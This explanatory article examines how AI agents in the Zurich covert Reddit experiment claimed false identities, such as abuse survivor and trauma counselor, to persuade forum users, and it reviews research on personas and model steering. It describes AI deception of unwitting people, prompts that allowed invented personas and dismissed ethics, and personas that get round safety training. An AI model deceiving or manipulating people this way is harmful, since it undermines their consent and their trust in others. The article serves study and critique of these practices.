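# False identities in AI persuasion: how language models claim group membership and address the reader's own

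## The covert Reddit experiment and the two uses of identity it revealed

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that generates text after training on large amounts of human writing. People use LLMs to write arguments, which can draw on social identity in two ways. The model can write as if it belonged to a group, for instance as a nurse, a veteran or a crime survivor, although it is none of these. It can also tailor its argument to the group the reader seems to belong to.

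Both practices drew wide attention in April 2025, when the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit, told users that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for about four months. The researchers had used covert agents, which are AI-run accounts whose readers do not know that an AI is writing. In some comments, the agents claimed a particular race, profession or past trauma. Reddit later let the moderators release the text of the comments, so outsiders can read how the agents tried to change real users' minds.

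### Identity adoption and identity targeting

In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed, two communication researchers in Singapore, analyze the released comments and call the two practices identity adoption and identity targeting. In identity adoption, the writer claims a social, professional or experiential identity in the first person, which gives them the credibility of someone who knows the subject. "Experiential" refers to what a person has been through, such as migration, military service or abuse. In identity targeting, the text mentions demographic, political or experiential characteristics of the person addressed.

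Suppose a user posts that the law should forbid nurses to strike. An example of identity adoption is the reply "As a nurse with ten years of night shifts behind me, I can tell you that nobody on my ward walks out lightly." An example of identity targeting is "You're young and you live in a big city, so you've never had to worry about losing the only hospital in the county." A reply could use both. The argument "A strike ban removes the hospital's main reason to settle a pay dispute" doesn't refer to the identity of either the writer or the reader, so it uses neither.

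The released comments vary in the same way. Jaidka and Ahmed cite one comment that defends Costco's roast chicken and has no identity content, and another that both claims an identity and calls the reader a centrist. Another comment, which they count as targeting, discusses whether teenagers seek out psychiatric diagnoses because these are fashionable. The person addressed may not have been a teenager, so their coding is somewhat looser than their definition.

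Identity targeting, in which the text addresses the reader's identity, differs from personalization, in which the model is given facts about the reader so that it can tailor the message. A model given the profile of a conservative from Texas might choose an argument about property taxes and never mention Texas or conservatives. A model with no profile can still write "as a teacher, you must have seen this" if the reader's post mentions a classroom.

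### The forum and the delta

r/ChangeMyView has nearly four million members. A user posts an opinion there and invites others to argue against it. Under the forum's rules every direct reply must challenge at least one aspect of the opinion, while replies further down the thread may also agree. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider or modify the view, the poster awards it a delta, after the Greek letter Δ. The share of comments that earn a delta is their persuasive rate.

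r/ChangeMyView is unusually useful to persuasion researchers because its users publicly mark the comments that changed their minds. Most earlier experiments on persuasion by LLMs relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed. OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were using content from the forum. It used a downloaded copy of the forum's data and did not experiment on users, according to the moderators' account in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

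A delta can stand for a modest concession. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the Zurich researchers' anonymous extended abstract on their experiment, reproduces a thread in which a poster argued for higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. A commenter objected, got a rebuttal, and then suggested raising all teachers' pay. The poster called this a good argument and awarded a delta, but the exchange doesn't clearly show that the poster had given up the original view.

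### How the researchers ran the experiment

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers registered their plan in advance and built a six-step pipeline, using language models for most of the steps.

1. **Filtering.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, checked each new post with the help of web search. It screened out posts that called for knowledge of anything after December 2023, because the training data of at least one of the models in use ended there.
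2. **Random assignment.** Each remaining post went at random to one of three arms. The researchers balanced the arms by topic and by readability, so that no arm would receive most of the posts on one subject or most of the simple ones.
3. **Profiling.** In one arm, Personalization, an LLM read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
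4. **Drafting.** Models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post.
5. **Selection.** Another LLM acted as judge in a knockout tournament among the 16 candidates. With 16 entrants, the winner had to survive four rounds.
6. **Posting.** A semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay, centred on 15 minutes and never shorter than 10 minutes or longer than three hours. A member of the team reviewed every comment for harmful content.

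In the Generic arm, the writing model received only the title and text of the post. In the Personalization arm, it also received the five inferred attributes. Both arms used a combination of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Community Aligned arm used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on older comments that had won deltas. They hoped this would help it match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

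404 Media printed the profiling prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The prompt gave the model six age bands, a short list of ethnicities, and three political labels (progressive, conservative, centrist) to choose from, with "unknown" as an option throughout. Location was free text. The prompt told the model to look for indirect clues such as regional slang, mentions of a first job, or the other forums a user visited. It also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and said the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

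Jaidka and Ahmed write that at least some of the agents were instructed to disregard ethical implications in their persuasive exchanges. The prompt 404 Media printed supports a narrower claim, since it went to the model that profiled the posters and contains no instructions for writing replies.

### The persuasive rates

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts, discarded those that later disappeared from the forum, and calculated their results from the remaining 478. *Can AI Change Your View?* gives the following figures, with 95% confidence intervals.

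| Source of the comments | Persuasive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Community Aligned | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

All three arms did far better than the human average. Among individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, Personalization would have placed in the 99th percentile, Generic in the 98th and Community Aligned in the 88th. Among the forum's most successful debaters, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began, they would have placed in the 98th, 96th and 75th percentiles, respectively.

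Personalization did only slightly better than Generic. If the three arms were about equal in size, each had about 160 posts, and the rates amount to roughly 29 deltas for Personalization and 27 for Generic. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that knowing the poster's age, race and politics helped the models. The arm that learned from the forum's winning comments came last.

It is harder to judge how far to trust the comparison with humans, mainly because the researchers excluded 583 deleted posts, more than half of the total. Posters who lost interest or disliked the replies may have been more likely to delete their posts and less likely to award a delta, in which case counting only the surviving posts inflates the rates. The bias could also run the other way, since people who changed their minds have some reason to take down their old opinions. In the worst case, where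 none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the combined rate for the three arms would fall from about 15% to between 6% and 7%. That is still more than twice the human figure, but the researchers do not state whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

Press totals also point to a lower rate. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%. That total includes every comment the accounts posted, and it may cover a longer period, because the researchers wrote their abstract while the experiment was still running. The two sets of figures therefore don't contradict each other, but the 18% applies only to a selected minority of the posts.

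The human baseline includes only direct replies to the poster and credits each reply with any delta awarded in the discussion beneath it, which favors the humans. But it also averages over all of those replies, presumably including one-line remarks, whereas a judge chose each AI comment as the best of 16 drafts. The AI comments also arrived early, when a poster is likely to be still reading, though the researchers report that their results held up when they controlled for the time between post and comment.

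Outsiders cannot check these analyses in a full paper, because the researchers wrote only an extended abstract, with two pages of text plus references and figures, and later decided against publication. The experiment also took place in a setting that favours persuasion, a forum where people ask for counter-arguments. In a later field experiment, a custom-built chatbot covertly argued against its users' prior view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that this shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question.

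### The identities the accounts claimed

The extended abstract describes how the researchers profiled the posters but does not mention the identities the accounts claimed. Those became widely known through the moderators' announcement, which listed, among others, a victim of rape, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* preserves several of the comments. In a thread about sexual violence against men, one account posed as a man who had been abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. The comment is long and has the hesitations of someone telling a true story. It mentions other boys who kept quiet, the reporting laws of the time, and the narrator's mixed feelings two decades later. It doesn't refer to the reader's identity, so it is identity adoption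 without targeting. Another account commented "as a Black man" on the difference between bias and racism.

A third comment is harder to classify. Its writer complained of people who generalize about whole demographic groups, called this "exactly what progressivism is supposed to fight against", and then claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The claim to work at a shelter is identity adoption. The remark about progressivism is identity targeting if the person addressed was a progressive, or seemed like one to the model, but it is impossible to tell from the comment alone.

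The researchers told the moderators that they had written none of these comments themselves but had checked each one before it appeared to make sure it was not harmful, so a person had read and approved the invented histories. A moderator, writing to Retraction Watch, argued that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation by making plainly untrue statements such as "I am a sexual assault survivor".

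The experiment cannot show whether such claims made comments more persuasive. The researchers varied what the model knew about the reader, but none of the three arms required the model to claim an identity or forbade it from doing so. A comment from any arm could in principle open with "as a nurse". The persuasion rates are for whole comments, so they do not separate the effect of any invented identity from the effects of facts, sources, tone and speed of reply.

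### Disclosure and aftermath

A year earlier, in April 2024, the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences was asked to review four studies on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called one of them, which involved LLM-driven agents in online forums, "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Such advice is not legally binding at Zurich. The forum prohibits bots and requires users to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers went ahead without telling the moderators, arguing that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

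The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. Jaidka and Ahmed describe it at one point as "halted following ethical backlash", but in their own chronology the objections came after it ended. The moderators told their users on 26 April. They also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the value of the insights. The researchers defended the study as a low-risk way to learn what malicious actors could already do.

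Two days after the announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that the company had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the research team. The researchers had reported that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI was behind the comments, and took this as a hint of how well a network of AI accounts could blend into a community. A Reddit spokesperson, however, told Research Live that the platform had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both statements can be true, since Reddit's safety teams have detection tools that ordinary readers lack.

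By the end of April the researchers had decided not to publish. They apologized to the forum's users and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They closed public access to their extended abstract, which remains available because Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy. The university formally warned the principal investigator but did not name the researchers. A university official told Retraction Watch that the university's ethics committees would review future studies more strictly. The faculty's committee intends to coordinate with online communities before an experiment begins.

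With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed worked from 1,532 comments by 33 accounts, about 250 fewer comments than the total in The Decoder. The median length was 226 words. They found identity adoption, identity targeting or both in over two-thirds of the comments. The archive does not record which model wrote a comment or which arm of the experiment it belonged to, so nobody can use it to tell whether the models with a profile of the reader referred to the reader's identity more often than the models without one.

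## Four views of what a simulated identity does

Writers on AI persuasion disagree about how readers are affected when a language model falsely claims to be, say, a nurse or an abuse survivor. Some hold that the claimed identity itself persuades, and others that people change their minds because of the information in the argument. Writers also disagree about whether a false identity wrongs the reader even if it changes nobody's mind, and whether it can be acceptable if it serves a good purpose or the reader is informed.

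### Identity is what persuades

After 2016, much of the worry about online persuasion was about targeting. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious for claims that it fitted messages to individual voters. Jaidka and Ahmed see a different concern in the released Reddit comments. They write that the core issue is no longer only who receives which message, "but who appears to ...".

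Their argument starts from "epistemic standing", their term for, roughly, a speaker's claim to be believed on a subject. A nurse has it about hospitals because of training, accountability to an employer and years on the ward. Forum readers usually can't check any of this, so they rely on the words that signal it, which they typically take as genuine. An LLM can produce the same words without nursing training, an employer or any experience on a ward.

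Jaidka and Ahmed use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgment and slow deliberation to explain why this might work. Readers may quickly accept a fluent argument from someone who seems to know the subject first-hand, without stopping to check it. A reader who sees a claim of "ten years of night shifts" may feel less need to ask for figures on nurses' strikes.

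The software developer Simon Willison came to a similar suspicion by looking at the experiment's design. In his blog post *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), he quotes a comment from an account that claimed to be a centre-right centrist with a Hispanic wife. The account described how her parents had come from El Salvador and what her relatives thought about immigration control, though none of these people existed. Willison also quotes a prompt the researchers planned to use, which told the model that it was "allowed to make up a persona" and to share details of its past experiences.

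An honest debater can draw only on their own experience, which may not be relevant to the post, while a model allowed to make up an identity can invent relevant experience every time. Willison therefore suggests that the experiment may have compared debaters who could fabricate with debaters who mostly told the truth, in which case a human liar might have done just as well.

Jaidka and Ahmed also did not directly measure the effect. They studied how the comments were built, and inferred from the text and earlier psychology research that the agents' rhetoric was "calibrated for persuasive efficiency".

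### Information is what persuades

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues offer the main rival explanation in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which reports a set of large experiments. They attribute the persuasive power of LLMs mainly to information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation, and hold that tailoring the message to the reader adds comparatively little.

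Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this with theories of politically motivated reasoning, whose proponents doubt that facts and evidence persuade people and recommend appealing to the audience's group identities instead. They favour the view that relevant facts persuade people even when those facts conflict with their identity, and they borrow the term "quasi-Bayesian" for this. A Bayesian reasoner revises a belief according to the strength of each new piece of evidence, and people may do the same less exactly. If so, someone who knows little about a subject should change their view more than someone who knows a lot, because more of the information is new to them.

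LLMs would be well suited to this kind of persuasion because they can produce many relevant claims almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this could let them outperform even elite human persuaders.

The same view explains why tailoring might add little. Tailoring helps only if different people respond differently to the same message. If a figure on hospital closures moves a young progressive and an elderly conservative by about the same amount, knowing which of them is reading doesn't help a model choose a better argument.

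"Information" here means claims that someone could fact-check, whether they are true or false, so a model that persuades through information can still mislead.

The case against identity adoption is also indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues compared telling models to supply facts with telling them to use psychological strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing (putting a position in terms of the audience's own values). Storytelling is the closest of these to identity adoption, but a model can tell a story about a nurse without claiming to be one. The researchers also limit their conclusion to these strategies as current AI carries them out.

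### A false identity is wrong whether or not it works

The r/ChangeMyView moderators argue that the experiment was unethical regardless of its results. In the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the post that told users about the experiment, they criticize its design but add that "even a properly designed study conducted in this way would be unethical". They give two main reasons, one about individuals and one about the community.

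For individuals, the problem is consent. People who post on the forum agree to have their opinions challenged, but not to take part in an experiment or to let a model search their history for personal attributes. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist quoted in Ho (2025), *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, says that informed consent matters because it "underpins respect for persons and supports individual autonomy". A false identity can undermine that autonomy even if the reader isn't persuaded, because the reader decides whether to reply and how much to reveal based on a false belief about who wrote the comment.

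Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, also objected on grounds other than how many people changed their minds. In a statement that 404 Media printed, he said the experiment violated "academic research and human rights norms" as well as Reddit's user agreement. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first, but distinguished observing members' data from actively manipulating members.

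The community's complaint is about trust. The CMV Mod Team call the forum "a decidedly human space that rejects undisclosed AI as a core value". One moderator, Logan MacGregor, felt violated by the experiment. He told Ho that he had left most other social media because it was toxic and had joined Reddit reluctantly, drawn by its first rule, "Remember the human".

In remarks that Retraction Watch reprinted, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. This loss of trust can harm members who never saw an AI comment. Once people know that some of the forum's abuse survivors were invented, they may doubt a real survivor who posts there.

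### A simulated identity can be legitimate

Some simulated identities seem harmless because the reader knows about them. Readers of a novel narrated by a murderer don't form a false belief about who is speaking, and neither does a user who has a chatbot play a hostile interviewer as practice for a job interview.

Harder cases arise when an artificial character tells stories about its own life. In *Engagement vs. Deceit*, Bickmore, Schulman and Yin (2009) describe an animated exercise counselor that talked with users every day. The designers gave it an invented human autobiography so that people would enjoy the conversations and stay with the program. They compared a counselor that told the stories as its own past with one that told them about humans it knew. The second version still contained fiction, but the counselor did not claim to have lived through the events.

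In *Embodied conversational agents*, Aylett et al. (2023) ask whether deception by such agents matters if it achieves a positive outcome. They also ask whether designers should use these agents to draw out sensitive information, and how much the vulnerability of some users should matter. Even someone who knows that a counselor is software might tell it more after it claims to have struggled with exercise.

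Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, examine these questions for people who care for a relative with dementia. Many caregivers look for support in online communities, where others reply with their own stories. But a reply may come too late, and caregivers may not want to admit guilt or resentment in public. An AI is available immediately and in private, and it expects no support in return.

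A model instructed to sound like a peer may write that it has "been in similar situations". Synthetic lived experience is language like this, written by a model and implying a past the model doesn't have. Goel and colleagues describe a "synthetic lived experience paradox", in which the words that make a reply comforting can also imply such a past.

Goel and colleagues would keep the warmth and drop the invented past. A model could write "many people who care for a parent feel this guilt", but not "I felt it with my own mother". They would also let a system pass on real caregivers' stories if it makes clear where they come from, and direct users to human peers when they need someone with lived experience. They defend a peer-like manner but don't accept the false claim, even when it serves a kind purpose.

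The Zurich researchers relied only on their purpose to justify the simulated identities, because their readers didn't know about the experiment. They told the forum that "an unaware setting was necessary", according to Ho, because people who have consented to an experiment may not behave as they would when a malicious actor approaches them unannounced. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, points to OpenAI's alternative of recruiting testers to evaluate posts from the same forum. The Zurich team would presumably reply that a tester who knows the task can't show how an unsuspecting user reacts.

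Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes a comment in which the researchers said the potential benefits of their research "substantially outweigh its risks", since malicious actors already had access to the same models. They also considered their presence on the forum negligible. Ho reports their estimate of 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that averages about 7,000.

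The researchers offered this defence for their own study and did not extend it to covert persuasion in general. *Can AI Change Your View?* ends by urging platforms to adopt detection, content verification and transparency measures, which might well have stopped the researchers' own accounts. Their planned prompt, as Willison quotes it, ruled out "deception and lying about facts and real events" just before it allowed the model to invent a persona. Whoever wrote it apparently did not regard a made-up biography as that kind of deception.

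The CMV Mod Team also disputes how far the university's approval covered what the researchers did. It says the ethics commission had authorized "values based arguments", and that the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without first consulting the commission.

### Which views can be true together

The information view and the moderators' view are compatible. A comment could receive a delta entirely because of its statistics and still contain a lie about who wrote it. If claims such as "as a nurse" had no effect on persuasion, that would count against Jaidka and Ahmed but would not affect the objection about consent. Proof that false identities are highly persuasive would not by itself show that using them is wrong, since true statements can be persuasive too.

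People can also believe both that identity persuades and that faking it is wrong. Jaidka and Ahmed do, since they suggest that future research guidelines may need to prohibit identity impersonation in forums for debate.

The two explanations of persuasion compete more directly, but they overlap. "Nobody on my ward walks out lightly" is both a claim about the speaker and testimony about nurses. Readers who believe it gain what looks like evidence, so a false identity could persuade partly by supplying false information. A count of fact-checkable claims may miss this, because nobody can check what an anonymous stranger says about their ward.

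The moderators and the designers of artificial characters disagree less than they seem to. The forum's core value is rejecting *undisclosed* AI, which leaves room elsewhere for characters that users know are artificial. The real conflict is over whether a good purpose can justify using a simulated identity without the reader's knowledge. Kerasidou takes a middle position, telling Ho that deception in research can be justified when its social value is high. MacGregor accepted the researchers' concern about AI and thought they meant well, but still judged their method wrong.

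### The questions on which they part

- How often do models claim an identity, and do they need prompting? If they do it only on instruction, responsibility rests mainly with whoever wrote the instruction. If they do it unasked, a company with no wish to deceive anyone could still end up with a chatbot that invents a past. The planned Zurich prompt falls in between, since it permitted a persona without requiring one.

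- Does identity adoption persuade? A fair test would give readers the same argument with and without the claimed identity. Jaidka and Ahmed would expect the claim to help. The information view predicts little difference, unless the claim brings new evidence with it.

- Does identity targeting persuade? Small gains from personalization don't settle this, because personalization need not show in the text.

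- Does AI disclosure remove the problem? Defenders of role-play rely on the reader's knowledge, and the moderators' central complaint is about concealment. Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure rules are enough. They want independent audits of how AI systems build credibility, in addition to checks on whether an AI is present.

- Does the size of the effect matter to the wrong? For the moderators, the deception is wrong even if it fails. The Zurich researchers' defence depends on weighing risks against benefits, and the effect enters on both sides. The more persuasive the comments were, the more important it was to learn about them, and the harder it becomes to call the experiment low-risk for the people who read them.

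## How a language model comes to speak as a member of a group

A model can write "as a nurse" without anyone telling it to, because people often introduce themselves this way in its training text and an introduction may fit the thread it is replying to. Operators can also cause such claims, deliberately or accidentally, by assigning the model a persona (the character it writes as), fine-tuning it on comments in which people describe themselves, or generating many drafts and posting only the best. The Zurich pipeline selected among drafts in all three arms and fine-tuned a model in one, and its planned prompt allowed a made-up persona.

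### Continuing a voice from the context

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in the context. The software running the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The probabilities are based on the training data, so the model in effect estimates how a document that begins like this one would continue.

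If three people in a thread about nurses' strikes have opened their replies by naming their jobs, a language model may well open the fourth with "I've worked in emergency care for six years", because that opening is typical of such a thread. No step in the model's calculation checks whether the writer has ever had a job.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot's dialogue as role-play. Developers place hidden text before the conversation to describe a character, and the model continues as such a character plausibly would. The user's messages then extend or overwrite the description, so a user can lead the model into a different role, even without meaning to. Shanahan and colleagues add that the vast majority of characters who refer to themselves in online dialogue are human. A model that continues human-like dialogue is therefore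 likely to write as someone with a body and a past, unless further training has discouraged it.

Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare the model to an improviser rather than to an actor who studies one part in advance. In their view, the model keeps many possible characters open at once, which they call a "superposition of simulacra". In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object but has not settled on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

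Regenerating a model's reply can also help to sort false statements. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a model that is making things up will give widely varying answers, while a model that has learned an incorrect fact will repeat it. An invented career should vary as the object in the game does, so a nurse with ten years of night shifts might become a hospice worker with six.

Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models, which are trained only to predict text. They say it is unclear how well the account fits the fine-tuned models that companies release.

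### The default persona and departures from it

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to released models. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict text. In post-training, developers then reward some responses and discourage others, which selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant.

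Because many of the characters in the training text are people, the Assistant keeps some human habits. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, quote Claude Sonnet 4.5 explaining a craving for sugar using phrases such as "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Models sometimes go further and invent personal histories even when they have not been assigned a persona. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they warn that researchers may find the internal patterns that remain from pre-training easiest to interpret, which would make the evidence look more favourable to their account than it is.

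Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three openly available models. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's normal answers. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, called the Assistant Axis. It runs from theatrical and fantastical characters at one end to the ordinary Assistant at the other.

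Lu and colleagues then steered the models, pushing them along the axis as they wrote. They gave the models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" and "Where did you come from?" Without steering, the models typically took on the role but still said they were language models. When they steered Qwen away from the Assistant, it said in the economist role that it had been born in São Paulo, and in the debugger role that it was Alex Carter, with "over a decade of experience". Qwen was the most likely of the three to present itself as human. Llama's invented identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman, and Gemma's were mostly nonhuman.

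Few users can alter a model's activations directly, but a conversation can also shift them. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them well away. The latest user message strongly predicted how close the next reply would be to the Assistant. The messages that moved models furthest away included emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice.

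A post about abuse with a request to reply in the style of the forum would combine two of these triggers. That might make a model more likely to falsely claim to be a survivor, but Lu and colleagues measured the models' position on the axis in these conversations and did not count identity claims.

### Instructions that assign a persona

An operator can assign a persona directly in a system prompt, a block of instructions that readers never see, instead of waiting for the model to drift into one. Answers from Lu and colleagues' unsteered models suggest that a model told "You are a lawyer" may play the role and still say that it is an AI, but an operator who wants to hide this can forbid the model to say so.

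Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, used a persona template that listed a political ideology, a communication style, a tone, a stance toward the other speaker, an age and a gender. Olejnik told the model not to reveal that it was an AI, but also ruled out personal names and affiliations. A model could follow these instructions by writing as an angry far-left activist without ever saying "as an activist", so an assigned persona need not lead to identity adoption.

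Safety training does little to stop a model from taking on an assigned persona. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65% to 89% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received only the question. Olejnik's prompts asked for political argument, which models are much less likely to refuse, and none of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

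### Fine-tuning on comments that won deltas

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce text like the examples it is trained on. If many of the delta-winning comments used to fine-tune the Community Aligned model open with the writer's job or experience, the model will learn to open that way too. These openings were presumably often true of the people who wrote them, but the model doesn't have the job or experience it claims.

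Marks and colleagues propose that training on a response makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would have written it, so the effect could go beyond copied phrases. In one of their examples, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the 19th century. Training on comments by people with jobs, families and political histories might similarly produce a character who has them.

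Instructions and training may act on the same parts of a network. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes patterns of network activity that control a model's character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, system prompts, examples in the context and training data can all strengthen or weaken these patterns. The traits include flattery and a tendency to make things up, but not membership of a profession.

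It is unknown how much of this happened in the Zurich experiment, because the released archive does not separate the experiment's arms and *Can AI Change Your View?* does not report how often the fine-tuned model claimed an identity.

### Selection among drafts

Letting a judge pick the best of 16 drafts in a knockout tournament, as the Zurich pipeline did, can make a rare feature common.

Suppose each of the 16 drafts independently has a 5% chance of containing an identity claim. The chance that at least one contains a claim is then about 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶). A judge that always preferred such drafts would raise the share of posted comments with an identity claim from 5% to 56%, without anyone asking for identity claims. If the chance per draft were 10%, the share would rise from 10% to 81%.

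The preference need not be so strong. Let p be the share of drafts with a claim at the start of a round, and q the chance that a draft with a claim beats one without. After the round, the share is p² + 2p(1 − p)q. Four rounds give these results:

| Judge's preference | Share of winners if 5% of drafts have a claim | Share of winners if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| None (q = 0.5) | 5% | 10% |
| Moderate (q = 0.7) | 17% | 32% |
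| Absolute (q = 1) | 56% | 81% |

A judge might develop such a preference even if its instructions don't mention identity. If it is asked to pick the most persuasive reply and rates vivid, personal writing highly, it will tend to choose drafts with an invented past.

These figures are only illustrative, because the Zurich researchers have published neither the share of drafts that contained identity claims nor the share of winning drafts that did. The assumption that drafts are independent is also doubtful, because one model answering one post may write much the same thing 16 times. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model asked 200 times to draw one of two outcomes gave the same answer every time, although it could correctly describe the intended split as 70 to 30. If all 16 drafts for each post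 agreed on whether to claim an identity, the judge's choice could not change the share, which would stay at 5%. Mixing several models, as two of the Zurich arms did, should restore some variety.

### How closely the simulated member resembles real ones

Most of the evidence on this comes from researchers who want to use LLMs in place of survey respondents. Argyle and colleagues made the early case for this in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, short first-person backstories describing a respondent's demographics and had it answer as that person. They called this method silicon sampling, and said it requires algorithmic fidelity, the ability to reproduce the attitudes of many different groups and their combinations. They concluded that GPT-3 had this ability for the US surveys they examined.

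Later results depend on the task. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a method that had LLMs react to product ideas in 57 surveys of personal-care products. The method reproduced the human ranking at about 90% of the reliability with which people repeat their own answers. The paper also cites a test on the European Social Survey in which models had to reproduce average answers by country. Adding the country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation with the real averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The label helped, but a correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

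A language model can match a group's average answers while misrepresenting its individual members. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared free-text answers from people and models. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers told four models, including GPT-4, to "Speak from the perspective of" a person with each identity. They removed explicit identity words from the answers and used six measures to test which set of human answers the models' text resembled more.

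Four models were asked what it is like to be a member of each group in American society, and their answers were compared on six measures, for a total of 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, with 48 comparisons per identity, the models' answers were closer to the imitations in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and members of Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic.

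When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said in one answer that it could not see pictures of crowds at the border, as if a view on immigration would naturally start from blindness. Its openings included "Hey girl!" when it answered as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when it answered as a White man.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. People seldom mention their race or disability when writing online, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone else writing about blind people. In line with this, names typical of Black Americans often produced answers closer to those of real Black participants than the label "Black man" or "Black woman" did, because authors' names accompany their writing more often than group labels do. Wang and colleagues did not test occupations. Nurses and veterans often identify themselves in arguments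 about hospitals or wars, so the training text may include more of their own words.

The second failure Wang and colleagues found is flattening, in which a model gives much the same answer each time while real members of a group disagree. They sorted the answers to each question into five categories. In 100 attempts, the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often complained that others ignored their pronouns, whereas one human participant explained that they used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as the human ones.

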